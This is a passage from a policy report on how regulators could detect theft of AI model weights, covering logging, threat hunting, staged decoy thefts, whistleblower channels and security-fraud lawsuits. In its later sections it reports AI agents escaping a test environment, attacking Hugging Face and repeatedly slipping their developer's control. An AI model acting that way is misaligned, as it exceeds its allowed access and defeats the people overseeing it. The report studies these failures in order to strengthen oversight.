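The 14-day median is a particularly poor guide to how long spies go undetected because it includes ransomware gangs, which have to reveal themselves to demand payment. The gangs notified the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. An intelligence service that has copied a model's weights has no reason to tell the victim.

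### SolarWinds, Microsoft and Salt Typhoon

Three well-documented state intrusions show how victims find spies and why they often can't reconstruct what the spies did.

Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many US agencies used to manage their networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the company's chief executive dated the breach to as early as January 2019. The Russians later hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, and nearly 18,000 customers received it, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). FireEye, a private security firm, exposed the campaign after detecting an intruder in its own systems in November 2020, up to 22 months after the Russians first broke into SolarWinds.

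The Justice Department had come close to finding them six months earlier. Schneier (2023), in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, quotes *Wired*'s report that in May 2020 the department noticed that one of its servers, running a trial version of Orion, was communicating with an unfamiliar system. The department did not realise what it had found. When investigators later tried to work out what the Russians had done, some agencies had logs going back 90 or 180 days and others had none. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) quotes GAO's warning that the Russians might still have undiscovered access.

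In 2023 Chinese hackers read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers forged passes to the email accounts using a digital signing key they had stolen from Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the hackers may have entered earlier than the date it published.

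The State Department, a Microsoft customer, found the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium service that logged access to its mailboxes, and its staff had written an alert for unusual access. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated when it went off again. The Commerce Department did not have the premium service, so Microsoft had not collected the logs the department needed to trace the hackers' earlier activity.

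Salt Typhoon's intrusions into American telecom companies lasted much longer. In December 2024, officials said the campaign had been under way for up to two years, and they confirmed a ninth victim later that month. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, found that in one case the hackers had kept access for more than three years. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the hackers erased logs, and many companies had not kept adequate logs in the first place. Officials expected that they would never learn some details of the campaign's scale.

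CISA had seen Salt Typhoon on federal networks before anyone knew about the telecom breaches. CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks* quotes Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, as saying that CISA first took the activity for a separate campaign. Like the Justice Department in 2020, CISA had evidence of a large operation but did not recognise it.

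The public still knows less about Salt Typhoon than about the Microsoft breach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon* criticizes the failure of an attempt to have the Cyber Safety Review Board investigate. Even the campaign's starting date is uncertain. Insurance Journal's *Chinese Hacked US Telecom a Year Before Known Wireless Breaches* (2025) reports an intrusion in 2023 that may have been part of it.

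All three operations were eventually discovered, so they are probably not the best hidden. States also keep trying after they are exposed. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a newly traced three-year operation by another Chinese group against government, defence and infrastructure networks.

### Why copied weights may leave no visible loss

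The theft of Microsoft's signing key is a good comparison for the theft of model weights because the hackers took a copy and left the original in place. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how they had obtained the key, but nine months after discovering the intrusion, it still did not know how or when they had done so.

Microsoft learned of the theft only because the hackers had to use the key on Microsoft's systems, where they left traces in a customer's logs. Someone who stole a model's weights could run them on private computers, where the lab wouldn't see them being used. Microsoft could also cancel the stolen key, which made any later attempt to use it stand out, whereas a lab can't cancel weights that have been copied.

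A lab may therefore have its best chance of detecting a theft while the thief is sending the weights out. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights fill 2 terabytes. A thief who stayed for 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage intrusions, would need to send out about 16 GB a day. That is about twice the 8 GB that CISA's testers accidentally sent out of a federal agency in one afternoon in 2023 without triggering its monitoring tools. A lab that blocks outbound traffic by default, as Anthropic says its clusters do, should find 16 GB a day much easier to spot. But the thief might instead take the weights from a cloud provider or recruit an employee to carry them out.

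### Required logging

After SolarWinds, a White House memo ordered federal agencies to keep better logs. It sets minimum retention periods and requires agencies to give CISA and the FBI access during investigations, according to PolicyRisk. A regulator could impose a similar duty on AI labs. Logs kept for 90 days, which Mandiant describes as standard, would no longer cover the start of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion by the time it was discovered. Labs should be able to afford to keep several years of records of who opened or copied the weights, because these records are far smaller than logs of all network traffic.

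A lab can detect a theft from its logs only if they cover the route the thief took. Mandiant warns that attackers can copy a virtual machine's disk directly from the underlying storage without logging in to the machine. A lab that recorded only logins would miss this. Intruders can also delete logs on a machine they control, so Mandiant recommends sending copies to central storage immediately and setting an alert if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

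Somebody also has to read the logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations closely analysed the log that had exposed the Microsoft hackers, and that smaller ones would find this difficult. A logging rule would therefore be more useful to a lab for investigating a theft it already suspected than for discovering one.

### Threat hunting

Threat hunters search a network for intruders without waiting for an alarm. T-Mobile's security staff did this for months in 2024 and caught Salt Typhoon early enough to avoid a widespread breach. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how the security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system at a data centre. A regulator that punished companies for finding intruders would have punished T-Mobile for this careful work.

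Outside threat hunters would be most useful at a lab that preferred not to look for intrusions. A regulator could choose them and send them in every year, so that the lab's lawyers had no say in whether a search took place. Like auditors, the hunters would be targets for spies.

Hunters also miss intrusions. CISA's hunters were already working at the State Department in June 2023 when the department's own alert caught the hackers. If a hunt finds half of all hidden thefts, a clean result cuts the chance that a careless lab has suffered one in the past year only from about 9% to 4.5%. A clean result also goes out of date quickly. After several telecom companies announced that they had removed or contained Salt Typhoon, experts told CyberScoop that such statements described one moment and didn't account for the many ways the hackers could return.

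### Warnings from intelligence services

An intelligence or law enforcement agency can sometimes discover a theft by investigating the attacker. During the Salt Typhoon investigation, information from CISA and companies helped law enforcement obtain copies of servers the hackers had rented. The copies showed how far the campaign had spread, and officials used them to warn victims who might not have detected the intrusions themselves.

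This kind of discovery does not depend on how well the lab monitors its systems. If an agency independently discovers 30% of all thefts, the yearly chance that it finds one the lab missed is 2.6% under low effort and 0.2% under high effort. A regulator would therefore have good reason to treat these cases as evidence of carelessness, even if it did not punish thefts that labs found and reported themselves.

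But they are rare, so it would take a fine of about $6.1 billion to close the $140 million gap between what high effort costs the hypothetical lab and what it saves. If the lab could pay only $500 million, the threat of a fine would justify less than $12 million a year in extra effort.

Agencies can also miss an operation, or keep quiet about one to protect a source. The Washington Times (2021) quotes Senator Mark Warner's complaint that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity operation had not detected the SolarWinds campaign before FireEye announced it. Agencies' warnings are too rare to be the main measure of a lab's effort, but they are still useful because a lab that receives one can search its logs, and governments can prepare for an adversary that has the model.

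### Staged thefts

Because few thefts are known, a regulator can stage its own by having testers try to copy decoy weights. Unlike with real thefts, the regulator would know about every attempt, including those the lab missed. Mandiant already advises companies to measure how long their staff take to detect a red team.

If the hypothetical lab detects staged thefts as often as real ones, it misses 85% of them with low effort and 20% with high effort. The table compares the fines a regulator would need to impose to make high effort worthwhile.

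| What the regulator fines | Chance under low effort | Chance under high effort | Fine needed | Average yearly fines for a high-effort lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theft the lab reports | 1.5% | 3.2% | No fine works | None |
| A theft an agency finds and the lab missed | 2.6% | 0.2% | $6.1 billion | $15 million |
| Missing one staged theft | 85% | 20% | $215 million | $43 million |
| Missing at least two of three staged thefts | 94% | 10% | $168 million | $17 million |

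Even with a single staged theft, the fine needed is smaller than the $280 million needed with the ordinary penetration test considered earlier. The result for three thefts assumes they are independent, so the testers should use different routes and people for each.

The main weakness is that defenders who knew about the test and could tell the decoy from the real weights could guard the decoy more closely. Testers may also be easier to catch than an intelligence service, in which case the lab's detection rate would be higher in tests than against real spies. The rate could still distinguish a lab that investigates alarms from one that ignores them.

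A regulator should also record when the lab noticed the intrusion. If the lab noticed only after all the weights had been copied, the government could warn others but the lab could not prevent the theft. If a thief were sending out a 2-terabyte weights file over 122 days, defenders who noticed on day 20 could stop the copying after about a sixth of the file had left, which would probably not be enough to run the model.

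## Whistleblowers

A staged theft shows whether a lab notices an intruder. If it doesn't, the lab's security staff often know why, because they saw managers postpone repairs and know which alarms their colleagues ignore. A whistleblower is an insider who passes such knowledge to someone who might act on it, like a director, regulator or journalist.

### What insiders can see

Suppose a lab requires two people to approve every request to access its model weights. An auditor who checks the records will find two names beside each request, but the people doing the work may be the only ones who know that the second person approves everything without reading it.

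Insiders also know what managers were told. CISA's testers learned from insiders at an infrastructure organisation that its leaders had given a known weakness low priority.

A whistleblower's tip can make an audit much more effective. An auditor who checks a sample of accounts will probably miss a single forgotten account that can copy a model's weights. An engineer who knew about the account could name it, and the auditor could then confirm that it existed without relying on the engineer's word.

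*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives in 2026, months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees feared that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. The newspaper saw the messages, so its account doesn't depend only on the employees' memories.

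OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The monitors' designers already knew what had happened, which makes detection easier, but the result still suggests that the two employees had asked for something useful. They had warned about how models behave in tests, not about theft, but managers who rush one kind of security work may well rush the other.

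A lack of warnings is much less informative than a warning. Staff may be satisfied, afraid or unaware of the problem, and in labs that restrict access to secrets, few people can see the whole system.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

The closest precedent for a security whistleblower at an AI lab is Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who became Twitter's head of security in November 2020. A few months earlier, intruders had used employees' tools to take over celebrities' accounts. Twitter dismissed Zatko in January 2022. That July he sent disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. CNN and the *Washington Post* published them in August.

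Zatko alleged that:

- about half of Twitter's 500,000 servers ran outdated software
- about half of its employees could reach sensitive live systems
- more than 30% of employees' computers had software updates turned off
- India's government had forced the company to employ one of its agents
- executives had misled the board and the FTC about security.

Twitter called this a false narrative full of inaccuracies and said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and leadership.

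Other evidence supports parts of his account. New York's financial regulator had investigated the 2020 account takeovers and criticised Twitter's access controls. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, though he did his spying years before Zatko arrived. In January 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that another former employee had told the authorities that engineers could still post from any account. These cases make Zatko's claims of weak access controls and foreign infiltration more plausible, but they do not confirm his figures or his claim about an Indian agent. No public ruling has settled those allegations.

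Zatko testified to the Senate in September 2022. Elon Musk, who was trying to withdraw from buying Twitter, added Zatko's allegations to his court case. He completed the purchase in October, before a trial, so no court publicly tested the allegations.

The case is relevant to AI labs because a 2011 settlement with the FTC already required Twitter to get independent assessments of its security programme every two years. If Zatko was right, a decade of compulsory assessments had failed to make serious weaknesses public. He told senators that the FTC let companies "grade their own homework".

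### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In its count of who exposed the frauds, employees accounted for about 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry-specific regulators also exposed many. The study could include only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show what share of all frauds are exposed by employees.

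Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often lets them claim part of what the government recovers. In industries without such rewards, they uncovered 14%. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so money may not explain the whole gap. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) found that accounting fraud fell at companies whose employees had newly become eligible for rewards, relative to companies whose employees could already claim them under state laws.

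Speaking up often damages an employee's career. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee claimed to have been dismissed, pushed out or given significantly different duties. AI researchers can have more to lose than most. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity to keep his right to criticise the company.

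If a whistleblower's reward were 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million to make up for a $2 million loss, or about $27 million if the employee expected only a 25% chance of success. California's SB 53 offers no reward, and 30% of its maximum fine of $1 million would be only $300,000. Rewards are therefore likely to help only where fines are large.

### Legal channels in December 2026

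| Channel | Who can use it or is protected | What they may report | Does a security weakness count if no law was broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees, but only some of them for dangers that break no law | Violations of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | Only if it creates a catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act tool | Employees, contractors, shareholders, directors and others with a professional connection | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | No, but the Act itself requires adequate security for the most capable models |
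| US securities programme | Any individual | Possible violations of securities law | No, but misleading investors about it may be a violation |
| Proposed federal AI law | Employees, plus contractors in one version | AI violations, dangers and security vulnerabilities | Yes |

#### California

SB 53 has two tiers of protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee with a contract under California law can report a violation of the act. Only "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken. An engineer who guards model weights would probably qualify, but a product engineer who came across an exposed password might not.

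The danger must be a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe on the scale that triggers the act's reporting duty. The definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, which helps an employee worried about badly protected weights. Nobody has to be hurt first, so an employee could report a theft that the lab itself had no duty to report.

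Weak security can also violate SB 53 directly. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. Any employee could report a lab for not following its framework. But if the framework promises little, the lab could have a serious security weakness without violating it.

The act protects covered employees who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a covered colleague able to investigate, but the list does not include journalists or outside researchers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, these developers must update the whistleblower monthly and normally share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

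Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections while amending the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis. This is a significant gap because contractors often have important access. The people who used Mythos Preview without permission in April worked for data-labelling vendors, and SB 53 would not have protected a colleague there who reported them.

#### The European Union

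The European Commission opened its AI Act whistleblower tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the tool's intended users. They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. An insider who thinks a lab's defences are inadequate can therefore describe them as a suspected breach of the Act, which is easier than showing that they might cause a catastrophe. However, "adequate" is vague, and the insider could be wrong.

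Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that legal protection against retaliation would start only in August 2026, nine months after the tool launched. That protection works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it would probably do little for an engineer fired by a lab in San Francisco, though the European Commission could still use the engineer's report.

#### American securities law

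The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. Anyone can send a tip, including a contractor or someone abroad. Privately held labs also sell shares, so they can violate securities law by lying to investors.

Poor security is not in itself a securities violation, so an employee would need evidence that the lab had misled investors, for example by claiming that only ten people could copy the weights when 300 could. The programme is therefore best suited to exposing false claims about security, and does not help against a lab that openly admits its security is weak.

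#### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would fill the main gap in whistleblower protection. It would protect employees who report an "AI security vulnerability", which includes a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. They would not have to identify a broken law or predict a catastrophe.

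The bill also covers "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this test for government employees for decades. They want further changes. So do Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators hired to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

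In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so employees could not yet rely on any of these protections. The Great American AI Act, a House draft that would override state AI laws, also contains whistleblower protections. Its effect on employees would depend on whether those were as good as the state protections it replaced.

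### What labs promise their employees

Five companies returned the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta answered its whistleblowing questions in detail, while Google DeepMind and Z.ai replied that nothing had changed since the previous year. The institute used these answers and public documents to score nine companies' policies from 0 to 10.

| Company | Whole policy | Protection for reports of poor risk management or cybersecurity | Safety exceptions to secrecy and non-disparagement terms |
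|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 10 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 10 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 10 | 7 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 10 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero can mean that the institute found no information, so the lowest scores don't prove that employees are unprotected. The high scores measure only written promises. Meta's written policy looks reasonable, but the company obtained an arbitration order against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks her non-disparagement agreement.

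None of the nine companies earned a point for measuring how well its reporting system works. Labs could at least publish how many security concerns staff raised and how many led to fixes. A high number of concerns would not necessarily be a bad sign. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements.

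### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the departing employees, refused to sign, and Vox revealed the terms in May 2024.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, press coverage, rather than a regulator, led it to begin releasing former employees from the terms. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged employees from talking to the authorities and made them give up whistleblower rewards.

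While OpenAI's earlier non-disparagement terms were in force, outsiders could learn almost nothing from former employees' silence, and few knew that the terms might explain it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it now uses non-disparagement terms only in specific mutual agreements. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict public statements, but they exempt internal reports and reports to regulators. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements.

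*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among Google DeepMind's London employees over legally binding restrictions on what they may say.

### False reports, leaks and technical judgement

A dismissed employee may want revenge, and a security engineer may sincerely overrate the importance of their own project. An employee who expects a reward has a reason to exaggerate, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the stronger financial incentives in health care led to more frivolous lawsuits. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, so a regulator needs a quick way to sort reports.

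Suppose that each year whistleblowers make serious reports about 30% of labs that put little effort into security and 10% of labs that put in a lot. A regulator that initially thought a lab was equally likely to be either kind would be 75% sure, after a report, that the lab was making little effort. That is a good reason to send an inspector, but not to impose a fine. If the regulator punishes only what it confirms, a false report takes up some of the lab's time and a true one can lead to a repair, whatever the whistleblower's motives.

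Labs have a stronger objection to uncontrolled leaks, because a precise description of a weakness is useful to a thief. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI had found that disappearing messages were turned on in their private chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers deny sharing confidential information. Twenty House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and why that justified firing them.

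The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and deleted messages may make it impossible to find out. SB 53's list of protected recipients would not cover chats with an outside researcher in any case. The dismissals could deter other employees whether or not OpenAI was justified, and so could Aschenbrenner's account of what followed his memo.

A lab can reasonably forbid staff from discussing security weaknesses with outsiders if staff have a safe official channel for reporting them. The first report need not contain the dangerous details. An employee could write that an account can bypass the two-person rule and offer to show an inspector at the lab. This is safer than emailing a network diagram to a government office whose own network may be compromised.

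The office that receives a whistleblower's report also needs someone who can understand it. SB 53 directs employees to the attorney general, whose lawyers may not know whether a cluster's access controls are sound. They could borrow specialists from CISA or send an independent auditor. A specialist or auditor could easily check some claims, such as how many people can copy the weights. A complaint that monitoring is "inadequate" is harder to settle, but they could ask the whistleblower which kind of theft the lab would miss, then have a red team stage it with decoy weights.

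## Lawsuits over false security claims

American law lets insiders sue a company on the government's behalf if it lied about its security to get federal money, so they don't have to rely on a regulator to act. Investors and state attorneys general can also sue over false security claims. If a case gets far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question managers under oath, which a private auditor can't do.

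### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. In a cybersecurity case, the plaintiff has to prove three things:

- The company made a false claim or statement to get federal money, for example that it met the security rules in its contract.
- It knew the statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest mistake is not enough.
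- The statement was material, meaning that it could have influenced the government's decision to pay.

The second condition gives labs less reason to avoid looking for problems. A lab that doesn't search for intruders may escape a duty to report them, but it can't safely sign a statement that its monitoring works.

The Supreme Court made materiality harder to prove in 2016, when it said that if an agency keeps paying a company after learning that it broke a rule, that is strong evidence that the rule did not matter to the agency. Anthropic publicly admits that a determined state could steal its models, so an agency that buys from it could hardly claim later that the company had hidden the risk.

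A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The insider who sued usually receives 15% to 25% of the money if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

### The recent cases

The Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud by contractors in October 2021. The table shows four of its 2025 settlements. The government did not need to prove a breach in any of them.

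| Company | Alleged false claim | Who exposed it | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | The software in its gene-sequencing machines met security standards | A former manager | $9.8 million |
| Raytheon | A network used for 29 defence contracts and subcontracts had the required protections | A former engineering director | $8.4 million |
| MORSECORP | Its security score was 104 out of 110 | An insider | $4.6 million |
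| Georgia Tech | Its security score was 98 out of 110 | Two members of its cybersecurity team | $875,000 |

MORSECORP's consultant reported in July 2022 that the company's score was −142, but the company did not correct its official score until June 2023, three months after the government sent it a subpoena. That delay made it hard to describe the false score as an honest mistake.

The Georgia Tech case concerned a laboratory that did cybersecurity research for the military. The government alleged that the lab had gone without antivirus software for years because the professor in charge objected to it, and that the university had calculated its score for a "fictitious" computing environment. Georgia Tech disputed the allegations, and the case settled before a court ruled on them.

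The law firm Hogan Lovells counts seven cybersecurity settlements in calendar year 2025, so at least four of the seven began with an insider. According to McLean, a lawyer at Akin, a Justice Department official counted nine settlements worth $52 million for the year. That total fits the government's fiscal year, which also includes two settlements from October 2024. One of those, with Pennsylvania State University, also began with an insider, bringing the count to at least five of nine. Outside assessments and government inspections had not uncovered these five cases.

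The department has continued to bring such cases. In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama defence contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle one. According to Alston & Bird, the government accused the company of lacking required controls on two Navy contracts between May 2021 and March 2025. Sidley, in *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026), says the agency that oversees defence contracts helped with the case, and treats it as a sign that prosecutors are examining contractors' self-assessments more closely.

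### Small sums and long delays

Cybersecurity cases accounted for less than 1% of the money recovered under the act in the 2025 financial year. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) puts total recoveries at more than $6.8 billion, compared with the $52 million from cybersecurity. The nine settlements averaged about $5.8 million. The hypothetical lab in the discussion of fines saves $140 million a year by making little effort, so it would have a financial reason to continue even if it paid $5.8 million every year.

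The legal maximum is much higher. If a lab received $200 million under a federal contract by lying about its security, and a court treated the whole payment as the government's loss, the lab would owe three times that, or $600 million. With a 25% chance that somebody proved the lie, the expected cost would be $150 million, slightly more than the lab saves in one year. But the lab could argue that the government lost much less because it received a working model.

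Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) describes the Georgia Tech settlement as smaller than people had expected. The two whistleblowers shared $201,250, a tenth of the value of the OpenAI equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk. Raytheon's whistleblower received about $1.5 million and Illumina's received $1.9 million, so even the larger rewards might not make up for losing a job at a frontier lab.

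The cases also take years. According to the Justice Department settlement agreement, the Georgia Tech insiders sued in July 2022 and the government joined them in February 2024. The university settled in September 2025. Raytheon's alleged failures began in 2015, a decade before it paid. Stolen model weights could be obsolete by the time such a case ended.

The act's main limit for AI labs is that it applies only when federal money is involved. A lab that exaggerated its protection of model weights in a blog post would not violate the act, but it might if it made the same claim to win a defence contract. Illumina is the closest precedent because, like the labs, it sold agencies a commercial product and made claims about the product's security.

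### SEC v. SolarWinds

Securities law covers false statements to investors, whether or not the company sells to the government. To prove fraud, the SEC usually has to show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important, although negligence is enough for some charges.

From late 2017, SolarWinds told customers in a "security statement" on its website that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. In October 2023, almost three years after the discovery of a Russian hacking operation that used its software, the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC quoted internal documents that contradicted the statement, including a 2018 presentation in which an engineer warned that someone who exploited a weakness in remote access "can basically do whatever without us detecting it".

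In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the SEC pursue its fraud claims over the security statement, pointing in particular to what it said about passwords and access. It did not matter that SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, because investors could read it too. He dismissed most of the other claims:

- SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts praised its security in terms too general for investors to rely on.
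- Its warnings to investors before the attack had described the danger of hacking in stark terms.
- Its first notices after the attack were not misleading, given what it knew at the time.
- The law on internal accounting controls covers financial accounting, so the SEC could not use it to punish weak cybersecurity.

The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, after a change in its leadership, and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case. No court decided whether the security statement was false. The 2024 ruling still matters to AI labs because they publish similar documents on their websites. A lab would have a weak defense if it wrongly stated that two people must approve all access to its weights, but it would probably not be liable for wrongly calling its security "world-class".

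### Companies that played down breaches

In October 2024, four technology companies affected by the same Russian operation paid penalties to the SEC for misleading investors about it. None admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

| Company | What it told investors, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Described hacking as a hypothetical risk when it knew of two intrusions | $4 million |
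| Avaya | Mentioned a limited number of emails but not at least 145 shared files | $1 million |
| Check Point | Described intrusions and their risks only in generic terms | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Left out what kind of code the hackers had taken and how many encrypted passwords | $990,000 |

Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented, arguing that the agency was judging the companies with the benefit of hindsight. The penalties came nearly four years after the operation became public and were tiny for companies of this size.

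Shareholders can win much more. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but it did not disclose this for months. Meanwhile, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet agreed to pay them $350 million in 2024, about 50 times the four SEC penalties combined. But shareholders can recover only their own losses, which could be small even if a foreign government stole a model.

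### What Anthropic's public offering changes

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. People who buy shares under such a filing can sue over an important false statement in it without proving that the company knew it was false. Anthropic's directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care, so people outside its security team have a financial reason to check its security claims.

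Every year, public companies must also describe how they manage cybersecurity risks and which managers and directors oversee them. The SEC's rule on disclosing material incidents would apply to Anthropic too.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors about many risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists cyber threats among the risks connected with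 China.

Investors can learn little from these warnings about how well Anthropic protects its weights. A company has good reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors who were warned will find it harder to claim later that the company misled them. SolarWinds benefited from this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate and thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger of AI "quite a lot", despite the length.

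The warnings could become more informative after a breach. The SEC penalized Unisys for writing that hackers might get into its systems when they already had. If Anthropic discovered a serious theft, it could not safely keep describing theft as only a possibility.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The suit concerns models that escaped a test environment rather than a break-in by thieves, but it will test whether a state can hold a lab to its public assurances about security.

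California's case against OpenAI relies on two laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public. Its public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. The state can prove a nuisance without showing that OpenAI said anything false, so a nuisance claim could also succeed against a lab that makes no promises.

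In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes these main allegations about OpenAI's safeguards:

- OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but it knew that its safeguards were not strong enough.
- It deliberately removed protections from models during experiments.
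- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, but the public learned of the higher one only because the state investigated. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, which limited the investigation.

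*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Other labs' models did break into real systems, which supports OpenAI's point that the problem is shared, but this does little to answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

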